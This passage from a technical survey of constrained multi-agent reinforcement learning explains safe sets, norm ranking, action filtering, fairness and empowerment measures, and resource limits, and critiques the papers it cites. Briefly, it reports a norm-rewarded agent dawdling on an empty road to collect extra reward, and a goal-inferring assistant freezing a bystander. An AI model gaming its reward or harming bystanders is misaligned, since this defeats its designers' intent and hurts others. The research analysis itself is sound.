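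For agents that share one reward, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) instead requires a safety margin h(s) to be at least zero in every state the agents visit. A state can meet this condition even when a later violation is unavoidable. Suppose a fish stock must never fall below 100 tonnes. If it stands at 105 tonnes and natural deaths will outnumber births by 10 tonnes next year, it will fall to 95 even if no one fishes. The agents therefore have to stay within a smaller set of states, from which they can remain safe indefinitely.

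To find this set, each agent learns a safety policy that ignores reward, alongside the task policy that it will actually use. The joint safety policy gives every state a safety value,

V(s) = γₕ min{h(s), V(next state)}

where γₕ is a discount factor. V(s) is at least zero exactly when the safety policy avoids every future violation from s. Each round of the algorithm then has three parts:

1. The agents take turns adjusting their safety policies to raise V, and the set of states with V ≥ 0 grows or stays the same.
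2. Inside this set, the agents take turns improving their task policies. Each picks the most rewarding action that keeps the next state in the set, given what the others do.
3. Outside the set, the agents copy their safety policies, since pursuing reward there makes little sense.

Taking turns keeps the computation manageable. With four agents and ten actions each, there are 10,000 joint actions to compare in each state but only 40 individual ones. But the agents may settle on a joint policy that isn't the best one. Li and Azizan prove that the algorithm reaches a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can improve the shared reward by itself without breaking the shared constraint. Suppose a fishing ground can bear one boat a day, and the less productive of two boats has the slot. Neither boat can increase the total catch by itself, because the first would lose its catch by staying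 in port and the second would break the limit by going out. Swapping would increase the total catch, but both boats would have to change at once. The safe set is limited in the same way, so the agents may avoid some states that they could have handled together.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and exact calculations. It extends to random environments if the agents treat every possible next state as one that must be safe, however unlikely it is. For larger problems, Li and Azizan replace the exact quantities with neural networks, and they say that the strict guarantees do not carry over. Their practical version also brings back a multiplier for each agent, which rises only if the estimated safety value is negative on average over a batch of states. A wide margin in some states can therefore offset a predicted violation in others, much as in the plain multiplier method. (A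 separate multiplier for each state would be stricter but harder to keep stable.)

They tested this version on three simulated robots, with two to four agents each controlling some of the joints. Limits applied to speed, tilt or height, depending on the robot. Over five training runs in each of six environments, the method earned much more reward than two existing constrained methods, with as few violations or fewer. Some of the extra reward may come from the underlying learning algorithm, which differs from that of the other two methods. On one robot, the new method even earned more reward than an unconstrained algorithm from the same family as those two. It also broke the speed limit heavily early in training, so the limit holds "in every state" only for the finished policy, at best.

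### Ranking requirements

With a priority order, the designer ranks the requirements instead of setting thresholds. The agent first minimises violations of the top requirement. Among the policies that do this equally well, it minimises violations of the next, and so on, with its ordinary reward last. A solution always exists, even when thresholds would conflict. The fleet that cannot both earn 4 and keep depletion within 2 would earn only 3.75 if conservation ranked first, and would deplete the stock by about 2.2 if earnings ranked first.

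Emery Neufeld and colleagues at TU Wien use priority orders to impose social, legal and ethical norms. They build on the "restraining bolt", a method that Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019. The designer writes a rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". A program turns the rule into an automaton that tracks the relevant history, such as "has left home but not yet reached the market". This record becomes part of the agent's state, and the agent gets an extra reward when it satisfies the rule.

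Rewarding compliance can backfire with conditional norms. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account by two of the researchers, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. Logically, this rule is also satisfied when there are no pedestrians, so an agent rewarded whenever it is satisfied may dawdle on an empty road to collect more reward. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore penalise violations instead. This also suits norms that apply only after another norm has been violated. For instance, a driver should keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind, but should leave extra room in front if the car behind gets too close. A separate penalty for each rule gives the driver a reason to follow the second after the first is broken.

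These are fixed penalties, and at first the designer had to find the weights by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan compute the weights from a ranking. Their algorithm finds the policies that are optimal for some set of weights, picks the one that fits the ranking, and solves a linear programme for the smallest weights that make that policy score higher than the others. An agent that learns an optimal policy with these weights is guaranteed to respect the ranking. As with ethical embedding, fixed weights work because the target is an extreme, the fewest possible violations.

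The main test of conflicting norms involves a merchant who gathers resources on a small map. The higher-ranked norm is to reach the market before sunset and the lower is to avoid dangerous areas, but every route to the market crosses one. With only the lower norm, the agent circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided another where it could have gathered more. The computed weight was 15.5 for the higher norm and 57.5 for the lower, so a designer who assumed that the more important norm needs the larger weight would have been wrong. The likely reason is that the merchant is paid for goods at the market, so its ordinary reward already supports the higher norm and works against the lower. Finding the two weights for this toy problem took about two and a half hours on a server, and in the worst case the amount of computation grows exponentially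 with the number of states.

Under a strict ranking, the agent also protects the top norm no matter how much the lower requirements lose. If every activity carries a slight risk of breaking the top norm, the agent gives up its task and all the other norms to reduce that risk. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, describe this problem and adopt a "fuzzy" preference, which accepts slightly worse compliance with a high norm in return for a large improvement on a lower one. They report better overall performance in the game Pac-Man, where neural networks replace the exact calculations. But the weights now come from a search over sample training runs, and the agent can again give up some compliance with the top norm for gains on lower ones.

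Letting an agent trade duties against each other can also cause problems. Neufeld (2023) uses Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* as an opening example in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A robot is ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous deposit. Obedience officially outranks self-preservation, but the order is weak, and the robot has a stronger duty than usual to protect itself because it is expensive. The two duties balance, so the robot circles the deposit endlessly. Under a strict ranking, it would have gone in and might have been destroyed.

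### Removing forbidden actions

The most direct way to enforce a constraint is to remove forbidden actions. In Neufeld's version, a logic program checks the available actions in each state and removes those that violate a norm, so the agent chooses only from the rest. If the program is correct and a permitted action exists, the agent cannot break the norm, even at the start of training. If every action violates some norm, the program allows a "lesser evil".

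Checking a constraint at every step suits rules about acts that are easy to recognise as they happen, such as entering a marine reserve or blocking another boat's way out of harbour, but not a fair distribution of the catch, which depends on what many agents do over a whole season. Checking one step at a time can also leave an agent unable to satisfy all its constraints. A boat that must stay out of the reserve and be home by dark can obey both rules until the only way home in time runs through the reserve. Li and Azizan prevent this by removing any action that leads out of the safe set, but their method requires knowing, or learning, where each action leads.

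With several agents, what one may do can depend on what the others are doing. If the fishing ground can support only one boat at once, a filter that checks each boat separately would still let two go out, because each trip is acceptable alone. Neufeld tested filtering and penalty-based training on simple computer games with a single learning agent, and found that both were effective but flawed and worked best together.

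## Making fairness measurable

A fairness constraint limits a number that measures how fairly work or income is divided, and there are many such measures. The common ones often give conflicting results, and agents that learn to satisfy one can do badly on another. Designers also have to decide whether the number describes a single episode or an average over many, which can matter as much as the choice of measure.

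### What each measure leaves out

Suppose three couriers share nine deliveries a day and earn the same fee for each one. If w lists the deliveries that each courier makes and n is the number of couriers, Jain's index, which Rajendra Jain and colleagues proposed in 1984, is

(Σw)² / (nΣw²)

For the split (6, 3, 0), the total is 9 and the squares add up to 45, so the index is 9²/(3 × 45) = 0.60. For (4, 4, 1), it is 81/99 = 0.82. An equal split gives 1, and the lowest possible value is 1/n, when one courier makes every delivery. More generally, if k of the n couriers split the work equally and the rest get none, the index is k/n. In a team of ten, a threshold of 0.9 therefore allows one courier to get nothing if the other nine split the work equally.

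The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It contains the same information as Jain's index, which equals 1/(1 + CV²). The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference over all ordered pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself, divided by twice the mean. Both CV and the Gini coefficient are 0 when all agents get the same amount. The simplest measure is the smallest share, the amount the worst-off agent gets.

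| Deliveries | Jain's index | CV | Gini | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3, 0) | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1 |
| (5, 2, 2) | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 2 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |

The first three measures give (4, 4, 1) and (5, 2, 2) the same score, although one courier gets much less than the others in the first case and much more in the second. The smallest share distinguishes these two cases, but it is the same for (4, 4, 1) as for (1, 1, 1). It also works only when the list records something agents want. If the list recorded unpaid night shifts, the worst-off agent would be the one with the largest number.

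All four measures are anonymous, so (6, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 6) score the same. *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) objects that such scores do not reveal which agents lose out. The measures also do not show whether the agents are entitled to equal amounts. If one courier works half days, comparing deliveries per hour probably makes more sense.

Parity between groups compares group averages instead of individuals. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies it with a single learning lender and a simulated population of 12,000 men and 12,000 women. The men start out wealthier, members of wealthier groups apply for more loans, and borrowers who repay get richer. Parity of outcome means the two groups have the same average wealth. Parity of opportunity means the lender approves creditworthy applicants from both groups at the same rate.

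The choice of fairness measure greatly affected the wealth gap between men and women. A lender that learned to maximise profit alone ended with a gap of 1,181 (in thousands of dollars). Adding a multiplier on the gap in approval rates (parity of opportunity) reduced the wealth gap only to 1,087. The lender approved both groups at nearly equal rates, but men applied about four times as often and so received about four times as many loans. A multiplier on the wealth gap itself (parity of outcome) reduced it to 72. Group averages also hid how many people never received a loan, which was 24% of the men and 21% of the women under parity of opportunity, but nobody under parity of outcome.

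### Equality by making everyone worse off

If each courier makes one delivery instead of the team splitting them (4, 4, 1), Jain's index rises to a perfect 1, but the team completes three deliveries instead of nine. Two couriers lose three deliveries each and the third gains nothing, which philosophers call "levelling down". In the lending simulation, Palit and colleagues tried seven fixed rules. Rejecting every applicant produced the smallest wealth gap because it left the gap at its starting value of 13. Approving everyone made both groups richer but widened the gap to 3,263.

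A constraint gives some protection, because the agents still look for the most productive policy that meets the threshold, but it does not rule out levelling down. Suppose the third courier can make only one delivery a day. With a threshold of 0.8 on Jain's index, the team can still choose (4, 4, 1). With a threshold of 0.9, the best it can do is (2, 2, 1), which scores 0.93. Output falls from nine deliveries to five, and the third courier is no better off. A threshold of 1 leaves only (1, 1, 1) or no deliveries.

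A minimum for each agent avoids this problem. If every courier must get at least one delivery, (4, 4, 1) is still allowed. But so is (7, 1, 1), so a designer who objects to large gaps for their own sake needs a second limit, and meeting it may waste output.

### Fair on average or fair every time

Suppose a different courier makes all nine deliveries on each of three days. The workloads are (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9). Each courier averages three deliveries a day, so the index of the averages is 1. But the index for each day is 1/3, the lowest possible value, so the average of the daily indices is 1/3.

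Researchers distinguish these two calculations as different goals for learning. If R is the list of total rewards in an episode and u is a function that turns the list into a single score, the goals are:

- Scalarised expected return: u(E[R]), the score of the average outcome.
- Expected scalarised return: E[u(R)], the average score of the outcomes.

If u is a weighted sum, the scalarised expected return and the expected scalarised return are always equal. Fairness measures are not weighted sums, so the order of averaging and scoring matters. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues illustrate this in *Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* with a team that serves two objectives, which could be the electricity supply of two neighbourhoods. The team's score is the product of the two rewards. It can get (5, 5) in every episode,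 or it can toss a coin between (11, 0) and (0, 11). The first policy scores 25 under either goal. The second averages (5.5, 5.5), so its scalarised expected return is 30.25, but its expected scalarised return is 0 because in every episode one neighbourhood gets nothing.

Making each episode fair can lower average returns. In another of their examples, the first policy gives (5, 2) or (3, 4) with equal probability, and the second gives (8, 0) or (1, 7). The second policy has the higher average for both objectives, (4.5, 3.5) against (4, 3), but its expected product is only 3.5, compared with 11 for the first. Someone who could save in good episodes for bad ones would want the second policy. Electricity customers without storage probably would not, and Chouaki and colleagues argue for scoring each episode in such cases. That score is still averaged over episodes, so ruling out very unfair ones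 requires one of the stricter forms of constraint.

The same problem can distort the evaluation of a method. Palit and colleagues trained each type of lender ten times. The gap of 72 under parity of outcome comes from averaging over the runs first, so runs that favoured men cancel runs that favoured women. The average of the ten separate gaps was 252, which is still far below 1,087, so the comparison still holds. Another version of their lender, designed to raise the approval rate of the worse-off group, had a gap of 208, but this figure hides large differences between runs. The standard deviation between runs was 1,329, and the runs differed in which group ended up ahead.

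### Costs that do not add up over time

The standard constrained problem adds up costs step by step, and learning algorithms rely on this when they judge an action by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. A fairness measure usually depends on each agent's total. If the three couriers take turns, each delivery on its own has an index of 1/3, but the whole day has an index of 1. Adding up the index over steps would therefore penalise a perfectly fair rota.

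One remedy is to apply the fairness cost once, at the end of the episode, and add the running totals to the state. The agents need those totals because the fairest choice for the next delivery depends on who made the earlier ones. Chouaki and colleagues build their learning algorithm this way. In an extended abstract of the same work, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) point out that agents often cannot observe the team's totals when they act. They also tested a version in which each agent tracks only its own contribution, and report that it was equally fair and more efficient on a delivery task. In both versions, the agents get feedback on fairness only at the end of the episode.

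If fairness on average is enough, a designer can sometimes replace one awkward measure with several ordinary constraints. With three couriers, requiring the worst-off courier's expected deliveries to be at least two is the same as setting three constraints, one for each courier, and each limits a sum over steps. Requiring every courier's expected deliveries to be within 20% of the mean takes six constraints, an upper and a lower limit for each courier. This is a reason to use minimums and tolerance bands instead of Jain's index or the Gini coefficient, at least where the designer has no strong preference between them.

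In a third approach, Palit and colleagues penalized the lender for each loan expected to enrich the wealthier group and rewarded it for each loan expected to enrich the poorer group. They did this because the decisions in one step changed the groups' average wealth by only about one part in 100,000, too little for the lender to learn from. The penalties and rewards added up to roughly the change in the wealth gap over an episode.

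### Max-min fairness with a constraint

Fairness can also be the objective instead of a constraint. In max-min learning, the agent tries to maximise the smallest return, which belongs to whoever is worst off. This avoids levelling down, because reducing the larger returns never improves the objective. *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) combines this objective with limits on other quantities, such as energy use. Its method uses one controller that serves several objectives, not several learning agents.

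The minimum is not a sum over steps, so the usual methods cannot maximise it directly. The solution starts from the fact that a weighted average of several returns is never below the smallest of them, and equals it if all the weight is on the smallest. The algorithm therefore keeps two sets of weights. The fairness weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and each constraint has an ordinary multiplier. Training repeats three steps:

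1. Find a good policy for the weighted sum of rewards and constraint terms.
2. Measure each objective's return and each constrained quantity under this policy.
3. Shift fairness weight towards the objectives with the lowest returns, and take a dual step on each multiplier.

Ties between policies are a problem here too, so Park and colleagues make the solution unique by adding a small bonus for randomness. The bonus changes the best achievable minimum by at most β log|A|/(1 − γ), where β is the size of the bonus and |A| is the number of actions. They prove that the algorithm converges to within a small error when there are finitely many states and actions and some technical conditions hold.

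They then tested a neural-network version on the heating and cooling of a simulated building, with the comfort of three groups of floors as the objectives and a limit of 180 on power use. Their method used 178.7 and gave the worst-off floors a comfort score of 639.8. A method that maximised average comfort under the same limit used 171.4 and scored 620.9. Two max-min methods without a constraint scored 653.6 and 664.3, but they used 202.1 and 276.9. At a simulated junction with 16 lanes and a limit on carbon dioxide, their method reduced waiting in the worst lane by about 9% compared with the constrained average method. These gains, averaged over five training runs, are modest, but the method stayed within the limit in both tests. The objective is the smallest of the expected returns, so the couriers who each do everything on one day in three would count as perfectly fair.

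### The Equity-Lagrangian Dual method

Nguyen and colleagues instead keep fairness as the constraint and total output as the objective. They wanted a measure that shows who is outside an acceptable range and by how much. The designer chooses a tolerance τ, and each agent has an "excess" equal to the distance between its outcome xᵢ and the mean x̄, beyond that tolerance:

eᵢ = max(0, |xᵢ − x̄| − τx̄)

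With τ = 0.2 and a mean of three deliveries, anything from 2.4 to 3.6 is acceptable. The excesses are (2.4, 0, 2.4) for the split (6, 3, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 1.4) for (4, 4, 1). The method then reduces the list to a single number, the Minimum Reallocation of Excess (MRE), which is half the sum of the distances between the excesses and their average:

MRE = ½ Σ|eᵢ − ē|

It is 1.6 for the first split and about 0.67 for the second. The constraint requires the expected MRE, divided by the number of agents, to stay within a threshold. Because the calculation happens after each episode, the method aims for fairness within episodes and not only on average.

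This measure has a serious flaw, because it captures how evenly the excesses are spread, not how large they are, and agents with far too little and agents with far too much both have an excess. Two agents are always equally far from their mean, so with two agents the MRE is zero however unequal their outcomes are. Four agents with outcomes (2, 2, 0, 0) also score zero. If one of the richer agents gives 1 to one of the poorer ones, the outcomes become (2, 1, 1, 0) and the MRE rises to 0.8. This contradicts the paper's claim that such a transfer never increases the MRE. A limit on the total excess would work better, since the total falls from 3.2 to 1.6 after the same transfer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest separating the excess above the mean from the excess below it, though their reason is ease of interpretation.

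Like the Gini coefficient, the MRE is anonymous, because swapping two agents' outcomes leaves it unchanged. The method accounts for identity through a second signal, which it uses when agents train separately. Each agent outside the acceptable range receives a penalty equal to the multiplier times its own excess, divided by the number of agents outside the range. This signal does depend on the size of the excess, so it may partly compensate for the flaw. When the agents train together, the method can instead use the MRE to penalize the whole team.

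The multiplier follows the usual dual steps. Designers can add the method to an existing algorithm without changing its networks. Nguyen and colleagues tried it with several, including FEN and SOTO, which were already designed for fairness, and COMA and WQMIX, which are general methods for cooperating agents. In one test, four agents shared a single server. The table gives averages over 100 runs, before and after adding the method.

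| Algorithm | Server use | Smallest share | CV | MRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.03 | 1.43 → 0.99 | 17.58 → 10.46 |
| FEN | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 1.04 → 0.81 | 10.90 → 7.43 |
| SOTO (Gini version) | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.71 → 1.44 | 22.87 → 17.90 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 → 0.78 | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.22 → 0.98 | 0.05 → 9.08 |

With the first three algorithms, the agents shared the server more equally with little or no drop in its use, but their shares were still far from equal. Under SOTO, one agent had almost a monopoly before the change (a CV of 1.71 corresponds to a Jain's index of about 0.25, the minimum for four agents), and the worst-off agent still got almost nothing afterwards.

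With WQMIX, however, the method made sharing less equal. The agents originally left the server idle most of the time but shared it almost equally. Adding the method more than doubled server use, but it also halved the smallest share and raised the MRE from 0.05 to 9.08. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably describe this as a move to a more productive regime, but their summary that the method reduced the MRE by about 20% to 60% does not cover this case. In a second game, where agents that collect more also grow faster, they report a lower MRE with similar total output.

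None of these comparisons includes a fixed penalty on the same measure, so they show the effect of adding a fairness cost but not whether a multiplier handles that cost better than a fixed weight would. Readers also cannot check whether any trained team satisfied the constraint, because Nguyen and colleagues tuned the threshold without reporting its value.

### Setting a threshold

A useful threshold is strict enough to change behaviour and loose enough for some policy to meet it. Measuring Jain's index under two policies helps to find one. If couriers who learn only to maximise output settle on (6, 3, 0), the index is 0.60, so any threshold at or below that has no effect. If the designer instead assigns each of the nine deliveries at random, the daily index averages about 0.84. If every courier can make every delivery, a threshold of 0.75 would therefore bind, and the team could meet it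 comfortably.

Palit and colleagues used a reference of this kind, a lender that approves each applicant with probability 0.5. They set their thresholds against it so that the constraints would limit profit but still be achievable. For parity of outcome, the wealth gap could be at most 12% of average wealth. For parity of opportunity, the approval rates of creditworthy men and women could differ by at most 10 percentage points. Four other constraints set minimum levels of wealth creation or approval, either for both groups together or for the worse-off group.

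The thresholds worked less well than intended. For four of the six constraints, including all three on approval rates, the multiplier soon fell to its lowest permitted value and stayed there for most or all of the run, so the lender went back to pursuing almost nothing but profit. The multiplier on wealth creation in the poorer group rose to its upper limit and stayed there because the lender kept missing the threshold. Only the multiplier on the wealth gap remained active without settling at either extreme. A lender that decides by coin flip treats both groups alike, so it easily satisfies a limit on the difference in approval rates. This shows that the limit is achievable, but only a comparison with the profit-maximising lender can show whether it binds. If the population changes in response to the lender, both checks need to cover the whole period of use.

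Palit and colleagues got their best overall result by fixing the weight of the wealth-gap penalty at 1.87, the level at which two of their learned multipliers had crossed during preliminary training. Profit rose from 1.30 million to 4.91 million, about two-thirds of what the lender could earn without any fairness term. The reported wealth gap fell from 72 to 46.5, though this difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Loans were less evenly spread within each group, with a Gini coefficient of almost 0.4 instead of less than 0.1. This is evidence that a learned multiplier does not always beat a fixed weight, but it comes from one simulation with one learning agent, and the researchers found the weight by running the multiplier method first.

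## Making autonomy and sustainability measurable

Fairness has established formulas, but autonomy has several meanings, and a measure of one can miss the others entirely. Autonomy can mean that an agent is free to make its own decisions, that it leaves people and other agents free to make theirs, or that it influences them without manipulating them. Sustainability is easier to quantify because its measures mostly count a stock or a flow, but the way learning algorithms add up these measures over time can hide a collapse.

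### Freedom to decide for oneself

The simplest cost is the number of interventions per episode, meaning the times a supervisor or another agent overrides what an agent chose to do. This count treats a touch on the tiller like a complete takeover. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, measure the size of the interventions instead. In their setting a person and a program steer the same vehicle. The person chooses an action, the program adds a correction a, and the vehicle carries out the sum. The program learns to

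minimise the expected size of a, subject to J ≥ d

where J is the return from a reward for general requirements, such as not crashing. This swaps the usual roles, since autonomy is the objective and performance is the constraint, with a learned multiplier. The constraint alone would have a trivial solution, because a program that cancels all of a driver's inputs and keeps the car stationary never hits anything. Schaff and Walter tried the method on a simulated lunar lander and a simulated quadrotor, with human and artificial pilots. They report many more successful flights and fewer crashes, although the program did not know where the pilots wanted to go.

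The average size of corrections ignores how much each one matters. Suppose one program adjusts a boat's heading by 0.1 at each of 100 steps to steady it in the waves, for a total of 10. Another program makes a single correction of 2 at the harbour mouth, which sends the boat to the northern fishing ground instead of the southern one. The second program's total is a fifth of the first's, but only the second program overrides the skipper's decision about where to fish.

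Agents can also lose control of their decisions by having to join a group. *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (Dong, Li et al., AAAI 2025) studies "federations" of agents that pool what they learn. Each agent has a policy for its own reward. The federation keeps one policy for the average reward of all agents and another for equal rewards, and it draws its members' policies towards these two. It does this with a fixed penalty on the squared distance between the policies' parameters, with a weight of 1 for average reward and 0.1 for equality in the experiments. An earlier version forced every agent to join, but the new one can operate with some agents outside the federation.

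A natural measure of lost autonomy is the number of agents that must take part against their will. However, agents in the experiments did not choose whether to join the federation. The researchers assigned half of them to it at the start and left free entry and exit to future work. In all three resource-sharing games where they compared the two groups, agents outside the federation earned less than members. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that membership serves an agent's own interest. It also shows a weakness of the measure, which is zero whenever agents may leave, even if they would lose most of their income by leaving. Mandatory membership gave the highest total return in these games, so voluntary membership may lower it, though the comparison was between all agents taking part and half of them.

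### The options left to others

An agent can limit other people's freedom without overriding anyone, for example by anchoring across the harbour mouth. To detect this, a designer can measure what the others can still do. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) does this for a helper that does not know the goals of the agent it assists, the leader. The paper's "discrete choice" measure counts the states the leader can reach within n steps. "Entropic choice" also accounts for how likely the leader is to end up in each state, using the entropy −Σ p log p. With base-2 logarithms, four equally likely destinations score 2 bits. If the leader goes to one of them 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time, the score is only about 0.24 bits.

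Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded the helper for increasing the leader's choice. In one grid game, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open for the leader. In another, the leader's goal was in a dead end. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because few states are within reach of a dead end. Looking further ahead solved the problem in this game, but the measure still gives every state equal value, so it can rise even when a person loses the one option they badly want.

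"Empowerment" measures how much an agent's own actions affect where it ends up. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it as the mutual information between the agent's next H actions and the state that follows them:

E = I(actions; state after H steps)

Empowerment is the number of bits of information that knowing an agent's actions provides about the resulting state. If a skipper heads for one of four fishing grounds with equal probability and always gets there, empowerment is 2 bits. If another boat blocks the way to two of the grounds, and the skipper stays in harbour whenever he chooses one of those, it falls to 1.5 bits. If someone disables the engine and the wind carries the boat to one of the four grounds at random, empowerment is zero. The boat can still reach all four grounds, and the entropy of its position is still 2 bits, so neither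 of the choice measures reflects the skipper's loss of control.

The measure also extends to larger groups. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the other agents' actions as noise that weakens the link between an agent's actions and its future state. The measure generally cannot be computed exactly in nonlinear environments, so the method uses a linear approximation.

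Yang and colleagues used empowerment to study assistants that help one user while a bystander shares the same space, a five-by-five grid with boxes that can block people's way. They measured how much empowerment the bystander lost over an episode, compared with an assistant that acts at random. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped reach it. The table gives the share of random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

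| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives have similar effects when the assistant can do little, but very different effects when it can do a lot. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and uses its freezing power to stop them. The other assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it already expects such movements.

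The result also depends on the baseline the designer picks, which determines whether failing to help counts as a loss of empowerment. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner, and the assistant leaves the box there because moving it would not help the user. This counts as a loss because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander. If the baseline were an assistant that does nothing, the loss would be zero.

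Empowerment as Yang and colleagues define it can also miss freedom that people have but don't use, because it depends on how they actually behave. A skipper who always goes to the same fishing ground scores zero, even if nothing stops them from going elsewhere, because their actions never vary. The original definition avoids this by taking the maximum over all possible ways of choosing actions, but that is harder to compute.

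As a remedy, Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. In 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. They point out that nobody knows the right weights. They did not test a constraint, such as a rule that nobody may lose more than 10% of their empowerment. A separate threshold for each bystander would prevent one person's gain from offsetting another's loss.

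### Freedom from manipulation

Persuasion can change what people want while leaving all their options open, so the costs described so far would mostly miss it. de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, measure exposure to persuasive messages. They simulate 80 agents in a network where a few "hubs" have many connections. Every ten steps, a language model (Llama-3.3-70B) proposes a campaign to make the agents cooperate more. The simulation adds variants and deliberately harmful alternatives, for a total of six candidates. The study compares three regimes:

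- Unconstrained: pick the campaign with the largest expected gain in cooperation.
- Filter only: reject campaigns that use fear, exaggerated or misleading claims, or an intensity above 0.8, and pick the most intense of the rest.
- Governed: apply the same filter, then pick the campaign with the best score after fixed penalties for things like manipulation risk and pressure on autonomy. This regime also cuts each dose of persuasion by 30% and makes its effect fade faster.

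The formula for autonomy is

autonomy = 1 − 0.18 × average of (exposure × susceptibility)

where exposure is the persuasion an agent has accumulated and susceptibility is a fixed trait of that agent. The combined score multiplies cooperation, autonomy, fairness and a measure of "epistemic integrity".

| | Governed | Filter only | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.873 |
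| Autonomy | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.867 |
| Average exposure | 0.135 | 0.370 | 1.235 |
| Combined score | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.645 |

The autonomy scores of 0.985 and 0.867 come from a simulation and a formula that the researchers wrote without data on how persuasion affects real people. Doubling the formula's factor of 0.18 to 0.36 would change the scores for the same runs to about 0.97 and 0.73. With every agent at the maximum exposure of 5 and an average susceptibility of 0.55, the score would still be about 0.5. A score of 0.867 therefore doesn't mean that agents keep 87% of their autonomy. The model also makes agents more likely to cooperate as their exposure rises, so the trade-off between cooperation and autonomy is an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

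The ranking of the regimes is more robust. It held in a replication with five random seeds, where average autonomy was 0.989, 0.965 and 0.892. (The paper says all its single-run values lie within the replication's 95% confidence intervals, but 0.985 and 0.867 do not.) The filter alone closed about four-fifths of the autonomy gap between the unconstrained and governed regimes. Campaigns chosen in the governed regime were only 11% less intense than those with the filter alone, but exposure was almost two-thirds lower. Most of this reduction probably comes from the smaller doses and faster fading.

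The study's "constitutional constraints" are a filter on actions combined with fixed penalties. It involves no dual training, since no agent learns a policy and no multiplier adjusts to a threshold. The study provides some evidence for removing forbidden actions, but it does not test whether a multiplier would work better than a fixed weight.

An autonomy score based on exposure doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from deception. Repeating a truthful storm warning every day to a receptive crew lowers the score, while one well-placed lie hardly changes it. Average exposure can also hide targeting. In the unconstrained regime, all ten campaigns targeted the hubs, so well-connected agents received far more persuasion than the rest. A designer who wants to prevent manipulation probably needs to limit each agent's exposure and separately ban false claims.

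### Budgets, stocks and averages

For sustainability, the main choice is whether to limit how much of a resource the agents take or require that a certain amount remain. Suppose a fishing ground holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each year the fleet takes its catch, and the remaining stock then grows by a quarter, up to the maximum. From a full stock, the fleet can take 20 tonnes a year forever, because the other 80 grow back to 100. A designer could limit the total catch to 200 tonnes over ten years, or require at least 50 tonnes to remain after each year's catch.

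| Catch | Total over ten years (at most 200) | Lowest stock (at least 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes every year | 200 | 80 |
| 100 tonnes in the first year, then none | 100 | 0 |
| 50 tonnes in the first year, then 12.5 a year | 162.5 | 50 |
| 20 tonnes a year for nine years, then 50 | 230 | 50 |

The second plan wipes out the fish with half the budget unused. The last one exceeds the budget, though the stock would recover within four years if the fleet stopped fishing. A budget works better for harms that accumulate, such as carbon dioxide emissions, where the total matters more than the timing. A minimum stock suits resources that grow back, but it lets the fleet run the stock down once, as in the third plan. After that, nobody can catch more than 12.5 tonnes a year without breaking the limit.

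A limit on the long-run average restricts the catch per year over an indefinite future. Over ten years, an average of 20 tonnes a year is the same limit as a total budget of 200 tonnes. Without an end date they differ, because the fleet eventually uses up a budget, while the average allows another 20 tonnes every year. Catches in any limited period also don't affect the long-run average. A fleet that overfishes for 50 years and then stays within the limit forever has the same long-run average as one that never overfished. An extinct fishery also meets the limit, because its long-run average catch is zero.

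A cost on the state of the stock avoids this last problem. For example, the cost could be 1 in every year when the stock is below its minimum, and 0 otherwise. The extinct fishery then has the highest possible average cost.

### How discounting hides a late collapse

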